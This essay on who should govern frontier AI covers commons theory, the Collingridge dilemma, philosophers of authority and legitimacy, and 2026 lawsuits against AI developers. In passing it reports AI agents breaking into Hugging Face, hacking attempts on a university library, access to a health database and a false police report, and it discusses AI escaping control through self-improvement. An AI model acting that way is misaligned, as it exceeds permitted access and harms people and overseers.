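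Standard theory predicted that people would overuse a shared resource unless an outside authority stopped them. Elinor Ostrom's research found many exceptions. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers grew more rice and shared water more fairly than those run by the government. In laboratory experiments, groups of eight could invest tokens in a common fund. A group earned the most if it invested 36 tokens in total, but theory predicted it would invest 64, and groups that could not talk invested even more. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the best possible return.

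Studies of American police found no case in which a large central department did better than small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But areas with only a few crime laboratories and radio services were more efficient. This suggests that hospitals, schools and national regulators might make their own rules for AI while sharing a few expert testing centres.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer some historical support for starting small. They looked at fifty older ways of keeping people accountable, from referees to second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

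Frontier developers share some advantages with Ostrom's successful groups, since there are few of them and their leaders know one another. But unlike farmers, who can see and fine anyone taking too much water, developers cannot easily see a rival's training runs and have no power to fine anyone.

The comparison with climate change has another limit. Every tonne of carbon that a city avoids emitting helps a little, whatever other cities do. Some AI risks are more like a sea wall in which each landowner builds one stretch. Water comes in at the lowest point, so raising the wall elsewhere does no good. Even for climate change, Ostrom herself thought that one country acting alone would be grossly inadequate.

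### What happens if nobody chooses

A race also determines which future we get, even if nobody wants it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example from social media, where TikTok's success pushed its competitors to fill their feeds with more recommended videos. Neither users nor legislators decided that feeds should work this way. Each company responded to its rivals, and market forces probably did not align revenue with the public's interests.

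Frontier developers face similar pressure and have committed far more money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Such contracts make it harder to choose a slower course later. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that a good future probably requires the whole industry to leave the "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang has an interest in what the industry does next, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition alone will produce a good outcome.

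Separate decisions also give the most reckless or mistaken developer too much influence. Suppose five developers each consider a dangerous step, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the step needs three votes out of five, the chance falls below 1%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016.

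The figures assume that the developers make mistakes independently. In practice they use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10% under either rule. Voting also helps only if somebody can stop a developer that loses the vote.

Many mistakes do little lasting harm, because the developer can withdraw a product or pay compensation. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control has to come before a decision that cannot be reversed. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of such a decision. Competition is a good way to discover which products work, but it relies on people surviving their failures and learning from them.

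### Standards that settle political questions

Even without a race to superintelligence, engineers can settle political questions while appearing to solve technical ones. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) starts with a change to the Chrome browser that Google announced in 2019. Previously, an ad blocker could inspect each request that a web page made and cancel it. Under the new design, it had to give Chrome a limited list of rules in advance. Google, which sells advertising, gave security and speed as its reasons. It banned no ad blocker, but the new design changed how much advertising people could block.

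Spam filters are a harder case because users gained when private systems replaced public ones. Volunteers once kept public lists of suspected spammers, and anyone could argue about who belonged on them. Large email providers replaced much of this with private filters trained on their own data. Users got less spam, but small senders lost most of their ability to find out why their messages disappeared or to contest the rules. The paper leaves open whether filtering could have improved as much without that loss.

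AI agents now depend on a similar standard. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common way for agents to connect to outside services, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it within months. The protocol affects which tools an agent may use and which personal data it may pass on. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to a foundation whose governing board is made up of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Anyone can propose a technical change, but organisations representing users have no formal place on the board and no way to appeal.

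A common standard is useful because without one, every company would have to build a separate connection for every agent. But the example weakens the claim that societies can avoid choosing a path by leaving decisions to many separate firms. Those firms often need shared rules, and whoever writes the rules makes some of the choices for everyone. Gamba and colleagues think users and the public can still change these rules because companies have not yet built too much on top of them.

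### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why such moments are easy to miss. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

Suppose a new standard for AI agents has ten features, and one will turn out to be harmful, but nobody can tell which. Redesigning a feature costs $1 million now and $20 million once thousands of companies rely on it. Redesigning all ten now costs $10 million, which is cheaper than waiting. If the standard had forty features, redesigning them all now would cost $40 million, and waiting would be cheaper.

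Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct. If the designers could spend $3 million now on a way to update the standard, and this cut the later repair to $5 million, the total would be $8 million, the lowest cost in either case. These sums leave out the harm people suffer before the repair, which could matter more than any of the financial costs.

Both halves of the dilemma appear in the argument about pausing AI. Amodei objected that a pause in 2023 would have come too early to teach researchers much. Supporters of an early limit worry that if an AI system escaped human control, the damage might be impossible to repair. In that case, Collingridge's advice amounts to slowing down before taking steps that nobody could correct.

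### Keeping good options open

Some philosophers would extend this advice to civilisation as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters. It would then enter a *long reflection*, perhaps lasting centuries, to work out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. William MacAskill has also defended the idea.

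MacAskill has since proposed aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate condition from which society can steer itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Its likely features include a low risk of catastrophe, power spread among many people, and real debate between different moral views. People with quite different hopes for AI could want all of these.

Even this plan requires choices about values. Publishing a model's weights keeps open the option of studying and using it without a company's permission, but the model can't then be withdrawn. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models, competition and several regulators, but admit that all three could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these policies cautiously for now, with a readiness to change course. Waiting also has disadvantages, since a patient who dies during a long reflection will not benefit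 from a medicine that AI discovers afterwards.

Keeping options open may also require an authority that can forbid others from closing them. If every country but one agreed to reflect, and the remaining country built a superintelligence that obeyed only its government, the reflection would end. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that enforcing a long reflection would need something close to a world government. MacAskill recognises the paradox that people might have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from permanently setting humanity's values.

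Whether anyone has to choose a path depends on how many people it takes to close an option. No single company can end human teaching, because millions of schools and parents would have to go along with it. Their separate choices help keep the option open, so nobody needs to forbid anything. But if one developer can close an option for everyone, somebody must be able to stop that developer. This power can be much narrower than a world government's. Under the deal in Plan A, for example, two countries would enforce a ceiling by inspecting each other's data centres.

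Other useful measures rely more on funding or disclosure than on prohibition. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals from groups including OpenAI and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry. Most of the proposals depended on skilled people and sound processes for managing risk, though they differed on which safety techniques worked. A government that hired more evaluators would therefore be better prepared for several possible policies without committing to one. It would still need the power to act if those evaluators found something dangerous.

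### When separate centres are enough

| | Separate centres can cope if | A common limit is needed if |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a mistake | Mostly the people who made the choice, or people who can make them pay | People everywhere who had no say |
| How caution adds up | Each centre's care reduces the total harm | The least careful developer can undo everyone else's care |
| Whether people can correct a mistake | They can do so in time, at a bearable cost | They cannot |
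| Whether others can see a danger coming | They can see it early enough to respond | A developer can hide it until too late |

An activity can need a common limit without meeting every condition in the right-hand column. The most important combination is harm that spreads to everyone and that nobody can correct. A school's choice of AI tutor meets neither condition, so schools can try different ones and copy what works. The protocol for AI agents lies in between. Separate companies can manage it as long as users can switch to an alternative and somebody outside the industry can challenge its rules.

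Recursive self-improvement is the strongest candidate for a common limit. Even Narayanan (2026), a leading advocate of the normal-technology view, says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement. In a separate note on Anthropic's measurements, he argues that people can stay in control if they oversee enough points in the research process, but that a fully closed loop could undermine that control. He thinks such a loop is a more important and practical target for regulation than computing-power thresholds.

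Researchers disagree about how close that loop is. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out both sides. In September, the writer Ramez Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of AI research and that progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's findings at Anthropic undermine the second claim. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas object instead that each advance takes more resources than the last, which could prevent a runaway process even if AI does much of the work.

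A limit on the closed loop would be worth having even if the sceptics are probably right. If no developer can yet run one, the limit would prevent almost nothing that companies do today. It would restrict far more of their work if officials drew the line too low, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Several regulators could enforce the same limit without a single authority above them, and it would leave nearly all other decisions about AI to the people who know most about how they use it.

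## What gives a body the right to decide, and whose say counts

A limit on recursive self-improvement that applied to all companies would bind even those that had argued against it. Whoever imposed it would need the power to enforce it and a reason why those companies ought to accept it. Philosophers disagree about what that reason could be, and their answers favour giving the decision to different people or institutions.

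### Orders, duties and consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates three meanings of political authority. A government may be justified in giving orders and enforcing them. Its orders may create duties, so that people ought to obey even when nobody is watching. Or both may be true, and the government may also have a right to rule that others must respect. Someone could think Washington was justified in forcing Anthropic to take Fable offline in June, yet deny that Anthropic had a moral duty to obey a letter that gave no specifics.

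John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that only consent could create a duty to obey a government, because nobody is born under anyone else's command. Few people have ever formally consented to their government, so Locke added that consent can be tacit. David Hume replied that a man whom others have carried onto a ship does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when the only way off is to jump into the sea.

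Consent does even less to justify an AI developer's decisions. Its customers accept terms of service, but people who never use AI would also suffer the consequences of a disaster and could not escape them by moving elsewhere. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into a boardroom, makes a proposal and treats the directors' silence as agreement. Their silence doesn't commit them to anything, because he had no right to put proposals to the board. For the same reason, the public's silence would not give a company permission to race to develop AI.

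### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer starts from the reasons people already have. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) sets out three conditions, which a ship entering an unfamiliar harbour can illustrate.

A harbour pilot's order replaces a captain's own opinion about the sandbanks, instead of being weighed against it, when three conditions hold. First, she has good reason to avoid the sandbanks and will avoid more of them by following the pilot's orders than by trusting her own judgement. Second, the pilot bases his orders on her reasons, so he doesn't send her the long way round to earn a bigger fee. Third, getting the answer right matters more than deciding for herself. A matchmaker, for example, might choose the captain a better husband than she would, but that gives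 the matchmaker no authority over whom she marries.

On this account, a regulator can have authority over a developer even if the developer makes fewer mistakes than the regulator. Suppose a company tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its staff are expert but eager to release, so they miss 4 dangerous models and wrongly hold back 1 safe one. Officials would miss only 1 dangerous model but would hold back 15 safe ones. The company makes 5 mistakes and the officials 16. If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company's mistakes add up to 41 and the officials' to 25, so the company does better by obeying the officials. If it is less than about 4.7 times as bad, the company does better by deciding for itself. Harm to strangers counts in this sum because the company has moral reasons as well as commercial ones.

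The account also fits the assurance game between developers, because a body that both sides obey helps each do what it already has reason to do. The body need not be national. Kirby explains that Raz gives consent and a sense of community only a small role, enough to make a difference in marginal cases. Foreign inspectors could therefore have authority over an American developer.

A law may have authority over one person and not another because people know different things. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz accepted that a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs. By the same reasoning, if a developer were better than the regulator at judging models and cared as much about strangers, it might have no duty to obey the regulator's judgments about models, except where companies had to act together.

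Secrecy is a problem for any authority of this kind. Kirby quotes Raz's later statement that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people can't reliably follow a good authority unless they can find out that it is one. A developer can hardly find that out about officials who use a classified test and an unpublished framework. But Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this requirement.

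Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz gives the wrong kind of reasons for authority. A retired accountant might manage her neighbour's savings better than he does, and he would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to order him to sell his shares. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, and David Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, make a related point about governments. Rondel argues that democratic decisions bind people partly because of how a democracy makes them, which a test of results leaves out.

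### "What makes you boss?"

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* breaks the argument for rule by experts into steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that an elite knows them. The philosopher David Estlund instead disputes the last step.

Estlund puts the objection this way in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, the truth of Catholicism would give Catholics the right to govern everyone else. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) compares this with medicine, where a doctor knows more than the patient but gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. Since most people have never consented to their government, he looks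 for a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Qualified views include many mistaken ones and exclude only views such as the belief that one race may rule another.

Frontier developers would have trouble passing this test. Specialists disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, so a reasonable citizen can doubt which of them are the experts. Estlund also points out that an educated group may share some unnoticed trait that skews its moral judgement. Developers' staff have a more obvious source of bias, since many own shares in the company.

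Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. If people wanted only fairness from democracy, they could toss a coin instead of voting. They prefer a vote because they expect it to produce better decisions than chance would. He compares democracy to a jury trial. The verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is mistaken, because trials tend to convict the guilty. Democratic laws bind in a similar way if they come from the most reliable procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. If a regulator working under such a law wrongly blocked a safe model, its order could still bind the developer.

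Nobody asked the public to agree to this procedure. Estlund answers that people would be wrong to refuse if asked, and that a wrongful refusal does not release them from the duty to obey. This is the least secure part of his theory, because it puts a duty on people who never accepted one.

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent rule, which universal suffrage violates. He concedes that people could also reasonably object to limiting the vote to competent citizens, but he thinks this would be less unjust. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that we don't have to choose between democracy and rule by the competent, because well-designed elections can select unusually competent people to govern. If they are right, legislators who hire good evaluators have a much better claim to decide the course of frontier AI development than unelected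 experts do.

In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff thinks that obeying an expert makes sense only if it doesn't leave people with much the same problem they had before. A voter who can't tell whether an AI model is dangerous may also be unable to tell which researcher to believe when two disagree.

### A fair procedure and a chance to object

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people often need a common decision on a question that divides them, with no neutral judge to say who is right. He argues that a majority vote respects them because it gives each opinion the same weight. Ana, who wants superintelligence by 2050, may lose a vote on a 90-day wait to Ben and his friends, but nobody has treated her view as worthless.

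One objection is that Estlund's coin toss also treats Ana and Ben equally. Waldron can reply that a coin toss ignores everyone's opinion, whereas one more vote for Ana's side can change the result. A greater difficulty for AI is that a vote is fair only among the people who can take part. When Congress votes on a training limit, the procedure may be fair to 340 million Americans, but it gives no say to a Kenyan who faces the same danger. A vote can't settle who should be included, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote.

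Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines *domination* as subjection to power that people cannot control, whether or not anyone abuses it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could whip him at any time. This account supports Karpf's complaint about the companies, but it counts equally against the June letter, which Anthropic had little chance to challenge before it took effect. Anthropic can therefore dominate strangers and also be dominated by the Commerce Department.

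Pettit's remedy includes elections and ways for people to contest particular decisions. But people can't contest decisions on equal terms, because a frontier developer can pay for years of litigation and a village beside its data centre probably can't. A right to object can also protect the status quo. If a company challenges a limit on the pace of AI development and keeps training until the case ends, people outside the company remain exposed to the danger the limit was meant to reduce.

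### Standards for institutions above the state

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for bodies like the World Trade Organization in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought requiring worldwide democracy was unreasonable because nobody knew how to create it. But they also thought the consent of governments alone was too weak a test, because many governments do not represent their people.

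Their standard requires an institution to have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in serious injustice, particularly violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its conduct must roughly match its stated goals and procedures. It must also release enough information for outsiders to judge whether it meets these conditions and press for changes.

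Belfield's inspection agency, which would begin with American allies, could meet most of these conditions. Plan A would do well on benefits if it stopped a race that nothing else could stop. Its weakness is consent, because one of its two founders is undemocratic and other countries would get something less than a vote. The democracies among them would have to be free to refuse, which would be difficult if they would lose access to AI by doing so.

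This standard disadvantages people in undemocratic countries, because their governments' consent counts for less and they get no other say. The test of benefits is also hard to apply. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely will see little benefit in an agency meant to prevent one, and may regard it as an obstacle to new medicines.

### Everyone affected, or everyone who must obey

The *all-affected principle* is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Suppose an American company is deciding whether to start a training run that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would kill 1 in 100 people in every country. Each person alive then faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it. That is about 82,000 expected deaths worldwide, 3,400 of them in the United States. About 96% of the people at risk live outside the United States.

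If the danger lasted, people born over the next 50 years would face it too, and none of them can vote or take part in a citizens' assembly today. At roughly 130 million births a year, there would be 6.5 billion of them, or 44% of everyone exposed.

The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) how hard it is to stop this expansion. Limiting the vote to people whom the decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. The losers may be people who die in a disaster if the company trains the model, or patients who would have benefited from a new drug if it doesn't. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

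Goodin recognised that this was impractical and considered weaker remedies, such as compensating outsiders for the harm a decision does them. People can be compensated for a polluted river, but not for their own deaths. He has suggested elsewhere that living voters can care about the interests of future people. That relies on voters' goodwill, which people are supposed not to need when they have votes of their own.

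Robert Nozick attacked the principle itself in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Being affected by a decision therefore doesn't always give someone a right to a say in it. The example is weaker against the Kenyan's claim, because the Kenyan may lose her life, while the rejected suitors lose something they had no right to.

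The *all-subjected principle* is narrower, giving a say only to people who must obey a rule. The two principles treat people differently when the United States considers a law to limit the training run:

| Person | Affected by the training run | Subject to the American law |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the company | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse in Ohio who never uses AI | Yes | Yes, as a citizen, though it orders her to do nothing |
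| A nurse in Kenya | Yes | No |
| An engineer at a Chinese developer | Yes | No |
| A child born in Ohio in 2050 | Yes, if the danger lasts | Only if the law is still in force |

The narrower principle matches how countries already choose their voters, and it explains why Americans should control American law. But it works better for orders than for risks. If there is no law and the company goes ahead, it has commanded nobody, so the principle gives outsiders no say in the most dangerous case. Being subject to a rule can also be interpreted broadly. Lutnick's letter gave orders only to Anthropic, but its purpose was to control what foreigners could use. Goodin argued in a later paper that states claim power over so much conduct abroad that this principle, too, leads towards a worldwide electorate.

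### How the claimants compare

None of these philosophers was writing about frontier AI, so the verdicts below are inferences from their tests. A dash means that Buchanan and Keohane's test, designed for global institutions, does not apply.

| Who decides | Raz | Estlund | Waldron | Pettit | Buchanan and Keohane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company, setting a pace for its rivals | Perhaps, on technical tests | No | No | No | – |
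| A president, by secret order | Perhaps, in an emergency | Doubtful | Partly: voters chose the president but not the rule | No | – |
| A regulator, under a public statute | Yes, if competent | Yes, if reliable | Yes, among citizens | Yes for developers, less so for others | – |
| A US–China treaty body | Yes, if it stops the race | Doubtful | No: most countries have no vote | No for other countries | Only if other democracies consent |
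| A worldwide citizens' assembly with binding power | Only if it uses expert advice well | Perhaps | Partly: equal chances but not equal votes | Only if people can challenge it | Only if democracies consent |

The widest disagreement is over the treaty body. If it prevented a catastrophe, Raz would have a strong reason to recognise its authority over developers, even if most of the world had no part in creating it. Pettit would object that the treaty would let two governments control a technology everyone else depended on, with nobody able to overrule them.

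The assembly could meet Estlund's standard of doing better than chance, because its members deliberate. But most people would have no vote in it, so it isn't supported by Waldron's argument for majority rule, which depends on everyone's opinion counting.

The regulator does best on these tests if the relevant public is the national one. The all-affected principle counts everyone at risk, and an American regulator would answer to about 4% of them. The other 96% would still be better off than under a company that answered to none of them, but they would depend on American officials caring about them.

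### Two attempts to judge AI governance

Two papers from 2026 apply ideas like these to existing institutions. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six arrangements on six qualities, including legitimacy and non-domination, from "strong" to "failing". Frontier developers' voluntary commitments get the lowest ratings, with "failing" on four qualities. The EU's AI Act is "strained" on both legitimacy and non-domination. The US medical device regulator gets the highest ratings, with only one below "adequate".

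Voluntary commitments score low partly because of how legitimacy is defined. An arrangement fails if private actors make quasi-governmental decisions without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected, so no privately run scheme of this kind could pass, however well it worked. That definition is reasonable, but a rating based on it isn't evidence for it.

Rost also finds that legitimacy is strained more consistently than an institution's ability to correct an AI system. The ratings support this only weakly, since legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and the ability to correct in three. One person made all the ratings, and changing a single one could remove the difference. The evidence is stronger for non-domination, which is strained or failing in five of the six cases.

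Two of the ratings are hard to defend together. The UK's AI Security Institute is rated as failing on the ability to correct AI systems because it can't compel developers to do anything, while the developers' own commitments are rated only "strained" because companies can correct themselves. But those same companies can still correct themselves when the institute tests their models. Rost's statement that no institution could make a frontier developer withdraw a model was also soon out of date. The paper appeared in April, and Lutnick's letter went out in June.

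Rost acknowledges most of these limits. He offers the patterns as hypotheses and asks others to repeat the ratings. He also admits that the worst-performing arrangements may do badly because they are weak institutions, not because the AI they oversee is so capable.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses legitimacy in the social sense, meaning that it depends on what people believe. Abiri wants legislatures and other bodies that people already recognise to make the important rules for AI. Abiri also wants officials to explain those rules in familiar terms, and people to be able to get an impartial review of decisions, with a real remedy if they win.

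The paper is persuasive on why companies can't get this recognition just by improving their procedures. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't explain why Meta should hold so much power over public speech. A safety committee at a frontier developer would have the same difficulty.

Public belief is a poor guide to who has a right to decide, however, because a developer could win it through advertising. Abiri cites research in which the appearance of legality, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made Chinese respondents more likely to see policies as legitimate, including online censorship. He says authoritarian states are not models to follow, and he insists on credible representation and reviews that can change outcomes. Those requirements make sense as standards of fairness,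 but public belief alone doesn't explain why they are necessary.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about rights

Better evidence could settle some of the argument between the claimants. Amodei's case for starting with developers rests mostly on factual claims, and much of it would no longer hold if government inspectors became as good as developers at spotting danger. Whether Trump is right to fear losing to China depends on how close China is and whether it would also slow down if the United States did. The case for a treaty depends on how often inspectors would catch cheating in time, and the case for a citizens' assembly depends partly on whether laypeople can weigh conflicting expert advice.

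Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Blanche's claim that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and not a company is about who has the right to decide, regardless of who has better judgement. Kratsios's objection to global governance is also about who has that right. Ryan wants exposed countries to help set the standards, but testing a model can't show whether they are entitled to. Nor can it show whether being chosen by lottery gives people a mandate.

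How much risk is acceptable is partly a question of measurement and partly a question of values. Evaluators may one day be able to say that a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but they can't measure whether a company has the right to impose that risk on a nurse in Kenya in return for medicines that might save her children.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what follows from them. If METR found that Anthropic judged danger better than any government did, a follower of Raz might conclude that Anthropic owed regulators less obedience, but a follower of Pettit would still want a body outside the company that could overrule it.

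## Who can challenge AI development in court

A court can overrule a developer, but only after someone with the right to sue brings a case. Between June and November 2026, four nonprofits and the attorneys general of ten states asked judges to change how OpenAI and other companies build AI. By mid-November, judges had decided little in these cases except which court should hear the first one.

### A harm of one's own

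To have standing in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 1992 the Supreme Court denied standing to conservationists who said that American-funded projects abroad threatened rare animals. Two of them had visited the places concerned, but neither had definite plans to go back.

It is hard to sue under this rule over a risk that everyone shares. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing any given person, including a nurse in Ohio. The Supreme Court has accepted lawsuits over future injuries that are "certainly impending" or that pose a substantial risk, and hers is probably neither. She also has little reason to hire a lawyer. American officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules, so removing her risk is worth about $130. Removing it for all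 340 million Americans is worth about $44 billion, but no individual has that much at stake.

People have sued anyway. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, argues for a legal duty of caution because today's decisions will shape the world that children and grandchildren inherit. That is a serious reason to slow down, but it applies equally to everyone's children, not just the plaintiff's.

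A plaintiff with a particular injury can sue more easily, but usually seeks a much narrower remedy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) describes a woman who said that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her and had sent them to her family and colleagues. She asked a judge to make OpenAI cut off his access, which could protect her without affecting any training run.

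A plaintiff with standing may still lack a claim that the law recognises. Survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and relatives of the victims have sued OpenAI because the accused gunman used ChatGPT. Their injuries are personal, but *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in November to dismiss the cases, arguing that they have no basis in established law.

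A state's attorney general can avoid much of this difficulty by suing on behalf of the public. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which gives these officials a better claim than a nonprofit to speak for the public and a reason to sue unpopular companies.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including unfair trade practices, negligence and *public nuisance*, which Florida defines as an annoyance to the community or harm to public health. Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as safe while it helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and addicted children. He asked for damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but did not specifically ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

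OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The complaint cited a federal law on children's privacy, but only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law, and it expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The two sides had spent 15 weeks without settling any question about AI when Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported her decision on 14 September.

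After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Uthmeier asked for much more. On 28 September he requested a temporary injunction, an order that would last while the case continued. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists six requests. Five concern how OpenAI treats ChatGPT's users and advertises to them, including a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The other would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. Read literally, this would cover a small translation program as well as a frontier model.

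Uthmeier relied heavily on OpenAI's own warnings. He wrote that its leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that he challenged Altman to join the request if Altman meant what he said about slowing down.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when confident in its safeguards. He said OpenAI wanted policies that applied to "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

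A company in an assurance game could sincerely give that reply, so OpenAI's failure to join Florida's request is weak evidence of hypocrisy. But Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that Altman had also told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could control them. As quoted, that statement doesn't depend on what rivals do. Florida can use it as evidence that the technology is dangerous, but it is not an admission that OpenAI broke Florida's consumer law.

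Florida's request for an emergency order against OpenAI could depend on which legal test the judge applies. In federal court, a plaintiff must usually show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of fairness between the parties favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest (Docket Alarm, 2025). Florida argues that its attorney general needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, by showing that the state is likely to win. If the judge agrees, OpenAI will have less opportunity to argue that an order against it alone would let its rivals take the market.

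Even a complete victory might not stop a training run. The Florida law that Uthmeier cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would apply outside Florida. A judge with jurisdiction over a company can sometimes issue orders that cover its conduct in other states, but this wording makes such an order harder to defend. If the injunction applied only in Florida, OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, could train the same model elsewhere.

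The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, so Cannon's decision on where to hear the case remained the latest significant ruling. A New York case suggests how a judge might respond to such a broad request. In November, New York's attorney general sought an emergency order against Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Judge Melissa Crane said she would be "reversed in a minute" if she granted everything before hearing the defence, according to Scripps News' *New York judge urges Kalshi compromise on under-21 sports bets*. She asked the two sides to agree on protections for customers under 21 instead. The cases differ because OpenAI can expect a hearing before any injunction, but the Florida judge may also find it easier to protect children than to halt research.

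### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, could sue on the public's behalf when he was attorney general of New Jersey, but the four groups must show that they have been harmed themselves.

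The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that the AI companies break this law by creating a public nuisance, endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

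The nonprofits want the judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. The order they seek would also forbid work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund says in the nonprofits' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, that the freeze should last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". A judge could take evidence on whether the technology is under control, but would have no obvious way to decide when the public had enough of a say.

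Standing may be the first serious obstacle. Californians narrowed the law by referendum in 2004, after lawyers used it to sue small businesses without an injured client. Private plaintiffs must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

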